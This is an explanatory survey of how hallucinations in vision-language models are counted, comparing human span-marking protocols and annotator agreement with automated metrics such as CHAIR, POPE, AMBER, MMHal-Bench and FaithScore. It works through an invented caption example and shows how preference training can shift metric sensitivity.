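# Human checks of hallucination in preference-trained vision-language models, compared with automated metrics

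## What is being counted, and why check it by hand?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and replies in text. People use such models to caption photographs and to answer questions about what a picture contains. The model usually combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, with a language model, which writes the reply piece by piece using those features as part of its input. InstructBLIP, a 2023 model used in several hallucination studies, follows this design. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) describes InstructBLIP as passing the image features to Vicuna, an existing language model whose weights stay frozen.

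Training on text makes a language model favour words that often occur together, whether or not the picture shows the things they name. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports that an older captioning system described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork" when there was no fork. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first as the next word, while a model given only the picture proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

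A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the image contradicts or does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers about images in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Omissions are not hallucinations, so a caption that leaves out half the scene can still contain none. A claim can be a hallucination without being false. The SHEEP guidelines tell annotators to mark "Thailand" when a model places a generic tropical beach there, because nothing in the picture shows the location, but not to mark "Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

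Some researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) also include statements that conflict with established knowledge, such as a model mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. They call these factuality hallucinations and use "faithfulness" only for mismatches with the input. Checking captions and answers about everyday photographs is mostly a matter of faithfulness.

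### The kinds of error

Most schemes cover the same few types of error but divide them up differently. The examples in the table come from the SHEEP guidelines. The shares come from *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), in which people corrected the false segments in answers that a model called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts.

| Type | Example | Share of human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "an umbrella", with none in the image | 41.2% |
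| Position | a person "behind" the car who stands next to it | 20.3% |
| Number | "three people", with two visible | 16.5% |
| Attribute | a blue shirt described as green | 10.0% |
| Action | a dog "running" that is lying down | 5.3% |
| Text in the image | a STOP sign read as "SHOP" | no separate figure |
| Unfounded inference | "The man is a teacher", with no classroom or other clue | no separate figure |

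A miscellaneous class makes up the remaining 6.8%. Objects are the largest class but account for less than half of the total, so a test that covers only objects misses most of it.

Newer work divides hallucinations into different categories. SHEEP has five labels: invention (the thing is not there), mischaracterization (the thing is there but the description is wrong), misread text, miscounting, and other. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels for a contest in which programs had to find the exact characters of text in an answer that were false. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that mischaracterization makes up 44.1% of the labels in the contest's English training data and invention 40.4%. Those shares do not describe ordinary use, because the questions came from two collections designed to trip models up, one with false premises and the other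 with oddities such as three-legged cats. *HalluScope* (2026) uses twelve types, which separate a wrong count of one kind of thing from a wrong comparison between two quantities.

Types of hallucination can be hard to tell apart. If a model calls a van a bus, it may have invented a bus or misdescribed a van. The SHEEP guidelines class this as misdescription, yet Mickus and colleagues found that confusion between invention and misdescription was one of the main sources of disagreement over type. Totals across all types are therefore safer to compare between studies than figures for any single type.

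### Preference training

According to *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), preference training is now the standard way to reduce object hallucination. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same image and request, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. People can supply the labels, as when Yu, Yao and colleagues treated each human-corrected answer as the better one and Muffin's original as the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. It adjusts the model more for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and it discourages drift from the starting model. Unlike earlier methods, DPO doesn't require training a separate model to score answers. In AI feedback, a model produces the labels instead. For *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had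 a language model split each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and put each claim to a vision-language model as a yes/no question. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a model produces this caption, invented for the purpose:

> Three people sit at a wooden table to the left of a window. A laptop and a teapot are on the table, and a dog sleeps under it.

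The image shows two people, a table to the right of the window, and no teapot. The rest of the caption, including the dog, is accurate. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators mark only the minimum that would need editing and prefer content words, so here they would mark "Three", "left" and "teapot". Each marked stretch is a hallucinated span, the exact words that an annotator judges false. The caption has 26 words and mentions six kinds of object (people, table, window, laptop, teapot, dog), which gives the following figures.

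| Unit | Formula | This caption |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level rate | outputs with at least one hallucination ÷ all outputs | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |
| Mention-level rate | mentioned objects that are not in the image ÷ all mentioned objects | 1 ÷ 6 = 16.7% |
| Word-level rate | false words ÷ all descriptive words | 3 ÷ 26 = 11.5% |
| Spans per response | hallucinated spans ÷ all outputs | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

These are the hand counts; an automated metric with a fixed list of objects can score the same caption quite differently.

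The response-level and mention-level rates come from CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. They worked with short captions, so their "per sentence" rate corresponds to the rate that later papers compute over whole answers. They counted only the 80 everyday object categories labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. Denominators vary in ways that are easy to overlook. On Object HalBench, an automated test descended from CHAIR, Yu, Yao and colleagues divide by the number of outputs that name at least one COCO object, so answers that name none are excluded.

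The word-level rate comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who leave out what they call analysis, meaning subjective remarks such as a caption's closing line about "the diversity and vibrancy of urban life". Implausible analysis, however, counts as inaccurate. They chose a per-word rate because a model that outputs nothing would get a perfect score on a plain count of errors, despite being useless.

The units respond to different changes. If training corrected the number and position in the caption above but left the teapot, the response-level rate would stay at 100%, while the word-level rate would fall to 3.8% and the spans from three to one. If the model instead added 26 true words and corrected nothing, the word-level rate would halve to 5.8%, but the caption would still contain three false statements. Both rates are accurate, but a paper that reports only one doesn't show which kind of change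 occurred.

The response-level rate also depends on how errors are spread across answers. For the same number of errors, it is lower when they are concentrated in fewer answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues compared GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, with a model they had trained themselves. The worst 45.6% of GPT-4V's hallucinated answers contained 75% of its errors, while for their own model the same share was spread over the worst 64.6%. Their annotators also recorded a response-level rate for each type of error. These rates do not add up to the overall rate, because one answer can contain several types of error. The invented caption would count once each under objects, positions and numbers, but only once in the total.

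The word-level rate has its own weakness, because it depends on how many words annotators mark for each mistake. An example in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) includes the article, marking "a banana" rather than just "banana". By that rule the caption has four false words, a rate of 15.4%. *HalLoc* (2025) uses a wider rule for wrong properties and relations, marking the objects involved as well as the faulty word. If a number counts as a property, this rule marks "Three people", "table", "left", "window" and "teapot", which is six of the 26 words, or 23.1%. The model has made the same three mistakes in each case. Word-level rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the annotators followed the same rule. The response-level rate is much less affected by this problem.

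### Why a falling score needs a hand check

The reference for judging an automated hallucination metric is a person who looks at the image and the answer together. Two numbers describe how good the metric is. Sensitivity is the share of truly hallucinated outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean outputs that it leaves unflagged.

- sensitivity = hallucinated outputs flagged ÷ all hallucinated outputs
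- specificity = clean outputs not flagged ÷ all clean outputs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct answer as the "positive" case, so its sensitivity is specificity in the definitions above, and vice versa.

A metric's sensitivity and specificity can change when the model changes. In a made-up example, a model writes 100 captions and people find hallucinations in 60 of them. The metric flags 48 of those 60, a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 clean captions, a specificity of 90%, so its score is 52%. Developers then train the model on preferences, which removes many invented objects, which the metric can detect, but does little about wrong positions and counts, which it cannot. People now find hallucinations in 50 captions. The metric flags 20 of these, a sensitivity of 40%, and 5 of the 50 clean ones, so its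 score is 25%.

The reported rate has halved, while the true rate has gone from 60% to 50%. The metric is the same, but the mixture of errors changed, and the metric's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% as a result. Had sensitivity stayed at 80%, the score would have dropped only to 45%, which slightly understates the real gain. An imperfect metric is tolerable for comparing a model before and after training as long as its error rates stay the same, but preference training may change them. Lee and colleagues make the general point that when a language model is the grader, a reported improvement may come from the grader's errors rather than from a better model.

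This possibility is worth taking seriously for vision-language models in particular. By subtraction, nearly 59% of the errors in the RLHF-V corrections were something other than a wrong object. Yu, Yao and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing tests covered either common objects or questions with very short answers. A year later, Yu, Zhang and colleagues wrote that common object hallucination was "mostly eliminated". If so, a test of common objects has little left to measure, and most of the remaining errors are of kinds it doesn't cover.

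Programs that look for every kind of error cannot yet replace people either. In the SHROOM-Visions contest, 27 teams tried to find the characters that annotators had marked as errors in answers from five vision-language models and in answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes. Vázquez and colleagues scored location by dividing the number of characters marked by both the program and the annotators by the number marked by either, so 1 is a perfect match. The best average across four languages was 0.51. Some of the shortfall may come from the annotators, who do not always agree with each other.

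Hand marking catches false statements but not omissions, so a model can improve its human score by saying less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* finds that preference-trained models name fewer categories of object, even though their captions stay long. Their captions must be 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those of a base model without preference training that stops earlier to name the same share of the objects in an image. Neither a comparison at equal length nor a count of false words reveals this. A drop in the human count is good evidence that the model makes fewer false statements, but someone also has to count the true ones to learn whether it still describes as much of the picture.

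## How do the automated metrics arrive at a score?

An annotator checks a caption by looking at the image, reading every word and marking the false ones. Automated metrics save most of this labour by replacing part of the process. Object matching and text-only judges replace the image with labels or a written description. Yes/no probes replace the model's own text with short answers to set questions. Claim checkers and learned detectors keep both the image and the text, but use a second model instead of a person to check one against the other.

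| Family | What it takes from the model | Reference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object matching | names of objects in a description | object labels for the image | mention-level and response-level rates |
| Text-only judging | a whole answer | object names and a human-written answer | a rating and a hallucination verdict |
| Yes/no probes | "yes" or "no" to a set question | the known right answer | accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
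| Claim checking | single claims split out of an answer | the image, through another model | share of claims that the image supports |
| Learned detectors | a sentence or an object name | labelled examples seen in training, usually with the image | true or hallucinated |

### Object matching

CHAIR starts by turning a caption into a list of objects. Rohrbach and colleagues split each sentence into words, make plurals singular, and look up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person". They handle two-word compounds separately, because otherwise "hot dog" would add "dog" to the list.

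The program then lists the objects in the image using two sources. The first is COCO's segmentation labels, which name the objects that annotators outlined. The second is the captions that people wrote for the same image, which go through the same synonym lookup. An object counts as present if either source has it. Both are necessary because people call many things a "table" that COCO's "dining table" label doesn't cover, while caption writers often leave out objects that are plainly there. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source wrongly raised the hallucination rates. The score consists of the two rates defined earlier, CHAIR_i for mentions and CHAIR_s for responses.

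Researchers now apply the metric to long descriptions as well as short captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts models with "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 tokens (word pieces) of output. CHAIR figures from two papers are hard to compare unless the prompt and the length limit match. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". For LLaVA, an early open model, average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIR_i from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIR_s from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA also went from slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_i to slightly worse.

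Object HalBench is the version that Yu, Yao and colleagues used to evaluate their preference-trained model. They drew 300 random images from the COCO validation set and wrote or borrowed eight prompts, all asking for a detailed description. They used ChatGPT instead of a synonym list to pick out the objects in each answer. They instructed it to assume that the answer is correct, list only visible objects that the answer explicitly mentions, and leave out properties such as colour and material. They found that extracting objects this way gave better precision and recall than exact word matching. They still used the COCO labels to determine which extracted objects were false.

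The mention-level rate has the same formula as CHAIR_i. The response-level rate differs from CHAIR_s because its denominator leaves out responses that name no COCO object. Suppose a model writes 100 descriptions, of which 20 name no COCO object and 16 name a false one. CHAIR_s is 16%, and the Object HalBench rate is 16 ÷ 80 = 20%. If training made 20 more of the clean descriptions so vague that they named no COCO object, the Object HalBench rate would rise to 16 ÷ 60 = 26.7%, even though the model made no new errors. Detailed descriptions of COCO photographs nearly always name a listed object, so the gap is probably small for them, but it would be larger for short answers.

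The invented caption from earlier shows what the procedure does to a single output:

> Three people sit at a wooden table to the left of a window. A laptop and a teapot are on the table, and a dog sleeps under it.

The three errors in the model's description are "Three", "left" and "teapot". Four of the six kinds of object (person, table, laptop and dog) are among COCO's 80, and the program drops the window and the teapot because they aren't. Suppose that neither the people who labelled the image nor the people who wrote its reference captions noticed the dog, which is half hidden under the table.

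| Count | Mention-level rate | Response-level rate | Marked as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 ÷ 6 = 16.7% | 100% | "Three", "left", "teapot" |
| Object matching, dog missing from the labels | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% | 100% | dog |
| Object matching, complete labels | 0 ÷ 4 = 0% | 0% | nothing |

(If the program counts the second "table" as a separate mention, the 25% becomes 20%.) When the dog is missing from the labels, the metric flags the one animal that is really there and misses all three errors. Its response-level verdict still matches the annotator's, because both mark the caption as containing a hallucination. When the labels are complete, the metric flags nothing, so its response-level verdict is wrong. A metric can therefore match people's judgments about which outputs contain hallucinations without matching any of the words they mark as hallucinated, and comparing response-level rates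 alone won't reveal this.

One remedy is a longer list of objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object, including background things such as carpets and floors. They ask the model to "Describe this image", extract the nouns with a standard language toolkit, and discard any noun that is not on their list. Let R be the objects that remain and A the objects annotated in the image. Then, for each response:

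- CHAIR = 1 − (objects in both R and A ÷ objects in R)
- Cover = objects in both R and A ÷ objects in A
- Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0

Each figure is an average over all responses. For example, if one description has one false object out of two and another has none out of eight, the average CHAIR is 25%, although only 10% of all mentions are false. Cover measures how much of the image the model describes, which the original CHAIR does not measure. A fourth figure, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent things annotators thought a model was likely to hallucinate in that image.

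AMBER's results also show why the two kinds of rate can rank models differently. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of nine models, at 4.6% against 5.5% for Qwen-VL, but a higher Hal than Qwen-VL, at 30.7% against 23.6%. It also covered more of the annotated objects, 67.1% against 49.4%. A model that mentions more objects has more chances to get at least one wrong, even if it is more reliable on each. Wang and colleagues also warn that the noun-extraction toolkit can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit and treat "water bottle" as a claim that there is water.

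The other remedy is to drop the fixed list. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, ALOHa was designed to overcome CHAIR's restriction to COCO objects and their synonyms. In *ALOHa* (2024), a language model extracts noun phrases, including attributes ("big dog", "purple shirt"), from the caption and from the human reference captions. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference phrases. The program then measures how similar each caption phrase is in meaning to each reference phrase, and the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for pairing two lists, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Each caption object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest of these. A caption that mentions a teapot would therefore score low if "teapot" had to be paired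 with "laptop bag". Because the score is a degree of similarity, someone has to choose a cut-off before using it to count hallucinated captions.

### Text-only judging

Checking object names isn't enough to tell whether a model answered "How many oysters can you see?" correctly. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built MMHal-Bench for open questions like this. It has 96 questions, each about a different image, across eight question types and twelve topics such as animals, food and vehicles. The types are object attributes, objects that are not in the image, comparison, counting, spatial relations, the surroundings, full description, and other questions, including reading text. Each type has twelve questions, so only an eighth of the test asks for a full description. Sun and colleagues kept questions on which one version of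 LLaVA hallucinated, so the test is harder than ordinary use, and hardest for that model.

GPT-4 does the grading. The version available to the public at the time accepted only text, so it never receives the image. Its prompt contains a definition of hallucination, five worked examples, and four items for the answer in hand:

1. the names of object categories in the image, from existing labels;
2. the question;
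3. a standard answer written by a person;
4. the model's answer.

GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then chooses one rating.

| | Not informative | Somewhat informative | Very informative | Very informative, with good analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| No hallucination | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A rating of 0 to 2 means the answer contains a hallucination, and 3 to 6 means it doesn't. Papers report the average rating, the share of answers with a hallucination, or both. Because any hallucination caps the rating at 2, a long answer with twenty true statements and one false one scores lower than a useless answer with no false statements. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend also running a benchmark that measures helpfulness.

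The average rating can also rise without a fall in the share of hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA on human preferences with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's average rose from 1.76 to 2.05, while its share of hallucinated answers went from 67% to 68%. The larger model's average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and its share from 55% to 57%. With 96 questions, one answer changes the share by about one percentage point, so the share hardly changed. The gain in the average must have come from more informative answers within each row of the table above, not from a drop in hallucination.

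GPT-4 judges answers without seeing the image, so it has to decide how to treat details that the reference doesn't mention. One of the five worked examples in its prompt shows a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach, and the model's answer puts the dog near the water. Neither the object names nor the human answer mentions water, and the example's analysis calls the claim false because there is "no water in the image". The person who wrote the analysis could have looked at the picture, but GPT-4 can only infer whether water is present. The prompt also warns that the human answer may not list every object and asks GPT-4 to be cautious.

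The same problem arises with the invented caption. Suppose the reference is "Two people are working on a laptop at a table beside a window", and the object names are person, table and laptop. GPT-4 can catch "Three", since the reference contradicts it, and the caption would score 2 at most. The reference doesn't specify which side of the window the table is on, so "left" probably passes. It mentions neither a teapot nor a dog. If GPT-4 counts unmentioned objects as absent, it rightly rejects the teapot and wrongly rejects the dog. If it accepts unmentioned objects, it accepts both. Sun and colleagues report 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people on the verdict for two models' answers, but that figure depends on how complete the references are.

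### Yes/no probes

Chen and colleagues call tests of free text "generative" and tests with a closed set of answers "discriminative". POPE, which Li and colleagues proposed because CHAIR moved so much with the prompt, is one of the earliest discriminative tests of hallucination. It asks "Is there a … in the image?" and checks whether the reply contains "yes" or "no". The 500 images come from COCO and each has more than three labelled objects. There are six questions per image, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. Li and colleagues choose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test:

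- **random**: any COCO objects that the image lacks;
- **popular**: the most frequent objects in the whole collection that the image lacks;
- **adversarial**: absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image.

The harder versions, popular and adversarial, are based on the finding that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in four models' captions were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

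POPE's main figure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" replies that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT did this on two of POPE's three versions. A bias toward "yes" also weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores depend less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIR's do. Li and colleagues compared four wordings of the question with four wordings of a caption request, and LLaVA's F1 varied much less (66.7% to 68.7%) than its CHAIR_i (10.5% to 18.8%). But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in their main tests, so its F1 was steady largely because it gave nearly the same answer every time.

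AMBER also has yes/no questions, but Wang and colleagues treat "no" as the positive class when computing precision and recall, whereas POPE uses "yes". A model that always says "yes" therefore gets a recall of zero on AMBER. mPLUG-Owl, which nearly always says "yes", has an F1 of about 67% on POPE and 18.9% on AMBER. Most of the gap comes from this difference in scoring, though the questions also differ. PhD, a 2025 benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, combines recall on "yes" questions with recall on "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

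AMBER's probes go beyond the existence of objects:

| Type | Questions | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4,924 | whether an absent object is in the image |
| Attribute | 7,628 | whether an object has a given state, number or action |
| Relation | 1,664 | whether two objects are in direct contact |

In AMBER, the right answer to every existence question is "no". The relation questions cover only contact, so none asks whether one thing is to the left or right of another. Wang and colleagues combine the description test and the probes into the AMBER Score, which is half of (1 − CHAIR + F1). For GPT-4V, in percentages, that is (100 − 4.6 + 87.4) ÷ 2 = 91.4. A rise in this score could come from better descriptions or only from better answers to the yes/no questions.

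None of these probes use the invented caption. POPE might include a question about a laptop but never one about the teapot, which is not a COCO object. If the labels omitted the dog, the adversarial version could select it as an absent object and mark a truthful "yes" as a mistake. An AMBER-style question, "Are there three people in this image?", would test the count, though a model can answer it correctly and still miscount when it writes freely.

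How well yes/no probes predict free text therefore has to be tested. Li and colleagues checked whether models' yes/no answers contradicted their captions. None of the 1,303 objects to which InstructBLIP said "no" appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 the figure was 5 of 1,445. MiniGPT-4 also said "yes" to 961 of the 1,034 objects it mentioned. These results are somewhat reassuring, but InstructBLIP's captions in that study averaged about eight words, which leaves little room for a contradiction. Sun and colleagues studied longer answers and found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with the model's detailed descriptions.

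### Claim checking and learned detectors

Claim checkers compare free text with the image and aim to cover every kind of error. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps. ChatGPT first splits the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical, since an analytical remark such as "this is a good way to relax" makes no claim that an image could confirm. It then breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, the smallest units of information, sorted into entities, relations, colours, counts and others. Finally, a vision-language model scores each fact 1 if the image supports it and 0 if not. With equal weights, the overall score is the share of facts that the image supports. A coarser version is the share of descriptive pieces that contain no hallucination.

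A perfect checker might split the invented caption like this:

| Kind | Facts | False |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | people, table, window, laptop, teapot, dog | teapot |
| Count | there are three people | three people |
| Relations | people at table; table left of window; laptop on table; teapot on table; dog under table | table left of window; teapot on table |
| Others | the table is wooden; the dog is asleep | none |

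Ten of the 14 facts are true, so the score is 71.4%. The coarser score is 33.3%, because only one of the three pieces is free of errors. This method catches all three mistakes, which object matching did not do with either set of labels. But it counts the teapot error twice, once as an object and once for its place on the table, and splitting the same caption differently would give a different percentage.

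Real checkers also make mistakes at each step. Jing and colleagues had people annotate answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, then compared every stage with those annotations. ChatGPT labelled 90.7% of the pieces correctly as descriptive or analytical. The best of seven verifiers judged 85.1% of the facts correctly, and the worst 67.2%. If a verifier is right about 85% of facts and its errors are independent, it has about a 20% chance of judging every fact correctly in a ten-fact description. Errors affect averages over many answers less, provided that wrong rejections and wrong approvals roughly cancel out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used a similar split-and-ask procedure to produce the training labels for RLAIF-V, so claim checking is used both to train models and to score them.

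A learned detector skips the explicit steps and uses a model trained on labelled examples to give the verdict directly. What it learns depends on who or what supplied the labels. *MetaToken* (2024) takes its labels from CHAIR, which marks each extracted object as true or hallucinated. A detector trained on these labels can learn to predict CHAIR's verdicts, including wrong ones, such as marking a real dog as hallucinated because the image's annotations left it out.

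Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, train a detector called VBackChecker to find what a single sentence describes in an image. If the description fits, the detector outputs a marker that triggers a second component to outline the matching region. If not, it outputs a rejection marker and explains the conflict, for example that the tree is on the left, not the right. The training set has 300,000 accurate descriptions and 500,000 false ones. For most of the false ones, another model inserted an error into an accurate description.

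To test VBackChecker on natural hallucinations, Guo and colleagues collected 3,000 object descriptions from 18 models. Three people checked each description against its image, and the majority verdict decided its label. VBackChecker caught 64.1% of the hallucinated descriptions and passed 60.9% of the clean ones, while FaithScore caught 75.3% and passed 44.6%. Overall accuracy was 62.5% for VBackChecker and 59.3% for FaithScore. About half of the descriptions were hallucinated, so guessing would get about 50%. GPT-4o, given the image, reached 68.3% when it also had to explain its verdict.

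VBackChecker's sensitivity also depended on which model had written the text. It detected 77.3% of the hallucinated descriptions from a small InternVL model and 31.8% of those from LLaVA-1.5. If the 3,000 descriptions were spread evenly, each model contributed about 167, so the individual percentages are rough, but a 45-point gap is too wide to be chance. A comparison of the two models using this detector would find a much smaller share of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and could easily wrongly rank it as more truthful.

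## How do people mark hallucinated spans, and do they agree with one another?

Guo and colleagues labeled each of their 3,000 object descriptions as hallucinated or not by a majority vote of three people. A vote makes sense because people judging the same sentence against the same image sometimes disagree. How often they disagree depends partly on what the instructions ask them to mark.

### Three marking protocols

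For M-HalDetect, a dataset meant for training and testing hallucination detectors, Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 COCO images and had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each. Ten annotators then worked through the 16,000 descriptions with a labelling tool from the company Scale AI. Each had first passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. An annotator saw an image with its four descriptions and sorted stretches of each sentence into four classes:

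- **accurate**: the objects exist, and what the text claims about them is right;
- **inaccurate**: an object is missing from the image, a description of it is wrong, or an interpretation is implausible;
- **analysis**: a subjective interpretation with no direct visual basis;
- **unsure**: a last resort for stretches that fit none of the others.

Annotators could leave words unmarked, and unmarked words count as accurate. Gunjal and colleagues allowed this to keep the work manageable in sentences with many segments, and noticed that people sometimes skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features". A false phrase that an annotator overlooks therefore counts the same as a phrase the annotator checked and approved, which lowers the measured hallucination rate.

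Long marks probably push the word-level rate the other way. Gunjal and colleagues report that few sentences were only partly inaccurate, which suggests that annotators often marked a whole sentence when one or two words in it were wrong. "Three people sit at a wooden table to the left of a window", from the invented caption, has 13 words, and an annotator following the SHEEP guidelines would mark two of them. An annotator who marks the whole sentence counts 11 correct words as false.

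MHumanEval, also called HumanEval, tests finished models. Yu, Yao and colleagues built it from 50 description prompts in Object HalBench and the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark the false segments in a model's 146 answers and classify each as objects, positions, numbers or other. The published rates are response-level, with one for each of the three named types and one for all types together. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues reused the test for RLAIF-V, they recorded only a verdict on each whole answer to save labour, so their version doesn't count false segments.

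Mickus and colleagues describe the SHEEP procedure in more detail. They recruited 12 fluent annotators, mostly European university students, for each of four languages and paid them about €15 an hour. One of the French annotators dropped out. After practising on throwaway items and attending a briefing, each person judged roughly 1,250 answers over a month, and three people judged each answer. Annotators who found nothing wrong had to write "No hallucination" in a comment box. This distinguishes checked answers from skipped ones, which the M-HalDetect rule cannot do for individual phrases.

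### How often two annotators agree

Gunjal and colleagues' conference paper gives no figure for agreement among the ten annotators. Yu, Yao and colleagues describe MHumanEval without saying how many people judged each answer or how often they agreed. Readers therefore can't tell from either account how closely a second team would reproduce the counts.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement on a related task, in which workers read two answers to the same question and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they saw no difference. They hired 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after a five-question qualification test. The workers agreed 69% of the time on a held-out set of pairs. One worker made 4,006 of the choices, roughly a quarter of the total, while the average was about 540.

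Yu, Yao and colleagues attribute low agreement between annotators to the ranking task. Long answers tend to have different strengths and flaws, and people who must pick an overall winner weigh these differently. The researchers therefore asked annotators to correct the false segments instead. Annotators made an average of 2.65 corrections per answer of about 64 words. The researchers say this greatly improved the quality of the annotations, but their evidence is that models learned more from the corrections. They don't report whether two people would have corrected the same segments.

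SHEEP is the best available test of that, and its results are not much better than 69%. Mickus and colleagues first measured whether annotators agree that an answer contains any hallucination at all, ignoring its type and location. Their score is a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, that fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes/no verdict:

score = 1 − 2 × (share of annotator pairs that disagree)

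A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score coin tosses would produce. Rearranging the formula gives the share of annotator pairs that agree. That share also gives the share of answers on which the three annotators split, because a split always puts two of the three pairs in disagreement. The last two columns show these shares.

| Answers | Score | Pairs that agree | Answers with a split verdict |
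|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of model outputs | 0.41 | about 70% | about 44% |
| Model outputs preselected by a model judge | 0.46 | about 73% | about 40% |
| Written by people, with a deliberate mistake | 0.57 | about 78% | about 32% |

On the same scale, 69% agreement on a choice between two options would score 0.38. People seem to disagree about as much when marking errors as when ranking answers, at least when they only have to judge whether an error exists.

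The human-written answers also show how often people miss mistakes. The writers had to put a mistake of one type into every answer, and a reader had to be able to find it from the image alone. In about 32% of these answers, at least one of the three annotators marked nothing while at least one other marked something. Even if only one annotator missed the mistake each time, the misses make up about 11% of all individual verdicts. One annotator's sensitivity on these answers is therefore at most about 89%, and lower if all three sometimes missed the same mistake. Some of the misses may be reasonable, because a writer and an annotator can disagree about whether a detail is wrong.

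People agree more often when they check text against text than against pictures. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of hallucinations in answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The gap is large, but not purely because pictures are harder to check than documents. RAGTruth's annotators also had university degrees and earned $25 an hour, and SHEEP's questions came from collections that elicit errors.

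Agreement also varies with the model that wrote the answer. In SHEEP, the agreement score for presence was 0.50 for Gemma 3, the largest of the five models, and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL, which correspond to agreement in about 75% and 65% of pairs. If a model's errors become subtler after preference training, people may agree less about its new answers than its old ones, and an agreement figure measured before training would not apply afterward.

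### What annotators disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. Mickus and colleagues print a French answer to a question about what a black sheep is doing, which says the sheep is grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked the entire 168-character answer, another marked two stretches totalling 111 characters, and the third marked four shorter stretches totalling 90. The three annotators' marks overlap on only 74 characters, or 44% of the answer (computed from the published positions).

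Mickus and colleagues measure this kind of agreement by applying the SHROOM-Visions overlap score (characters both people marked divided by characters either marked) to pairs of annotators. The average for the preselected outputs was 0.42, or 0.31 if both annotators also had to choose the same type of error. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that people saw different mistakes. If one person marks "Three" in the invented caption and another marks "Three people", they agree completely about the error but score 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42.

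Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, analysed the same annotations before building a detector. Depending on the language, only one of the three annotators had marked 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated. This is partly because some annotators, after marking a false property, also mark the correct elaboration that follows it. Ehsan and colleagues also attribute weak results in English to longer answers, which reduce agreement. This fits SHEEP's figures, in which English annotators agreed about the presence of a hallucination about as much as Italian ones did (0.47 and 0.46), but their marks overlapped less (0.35 and 0.43).

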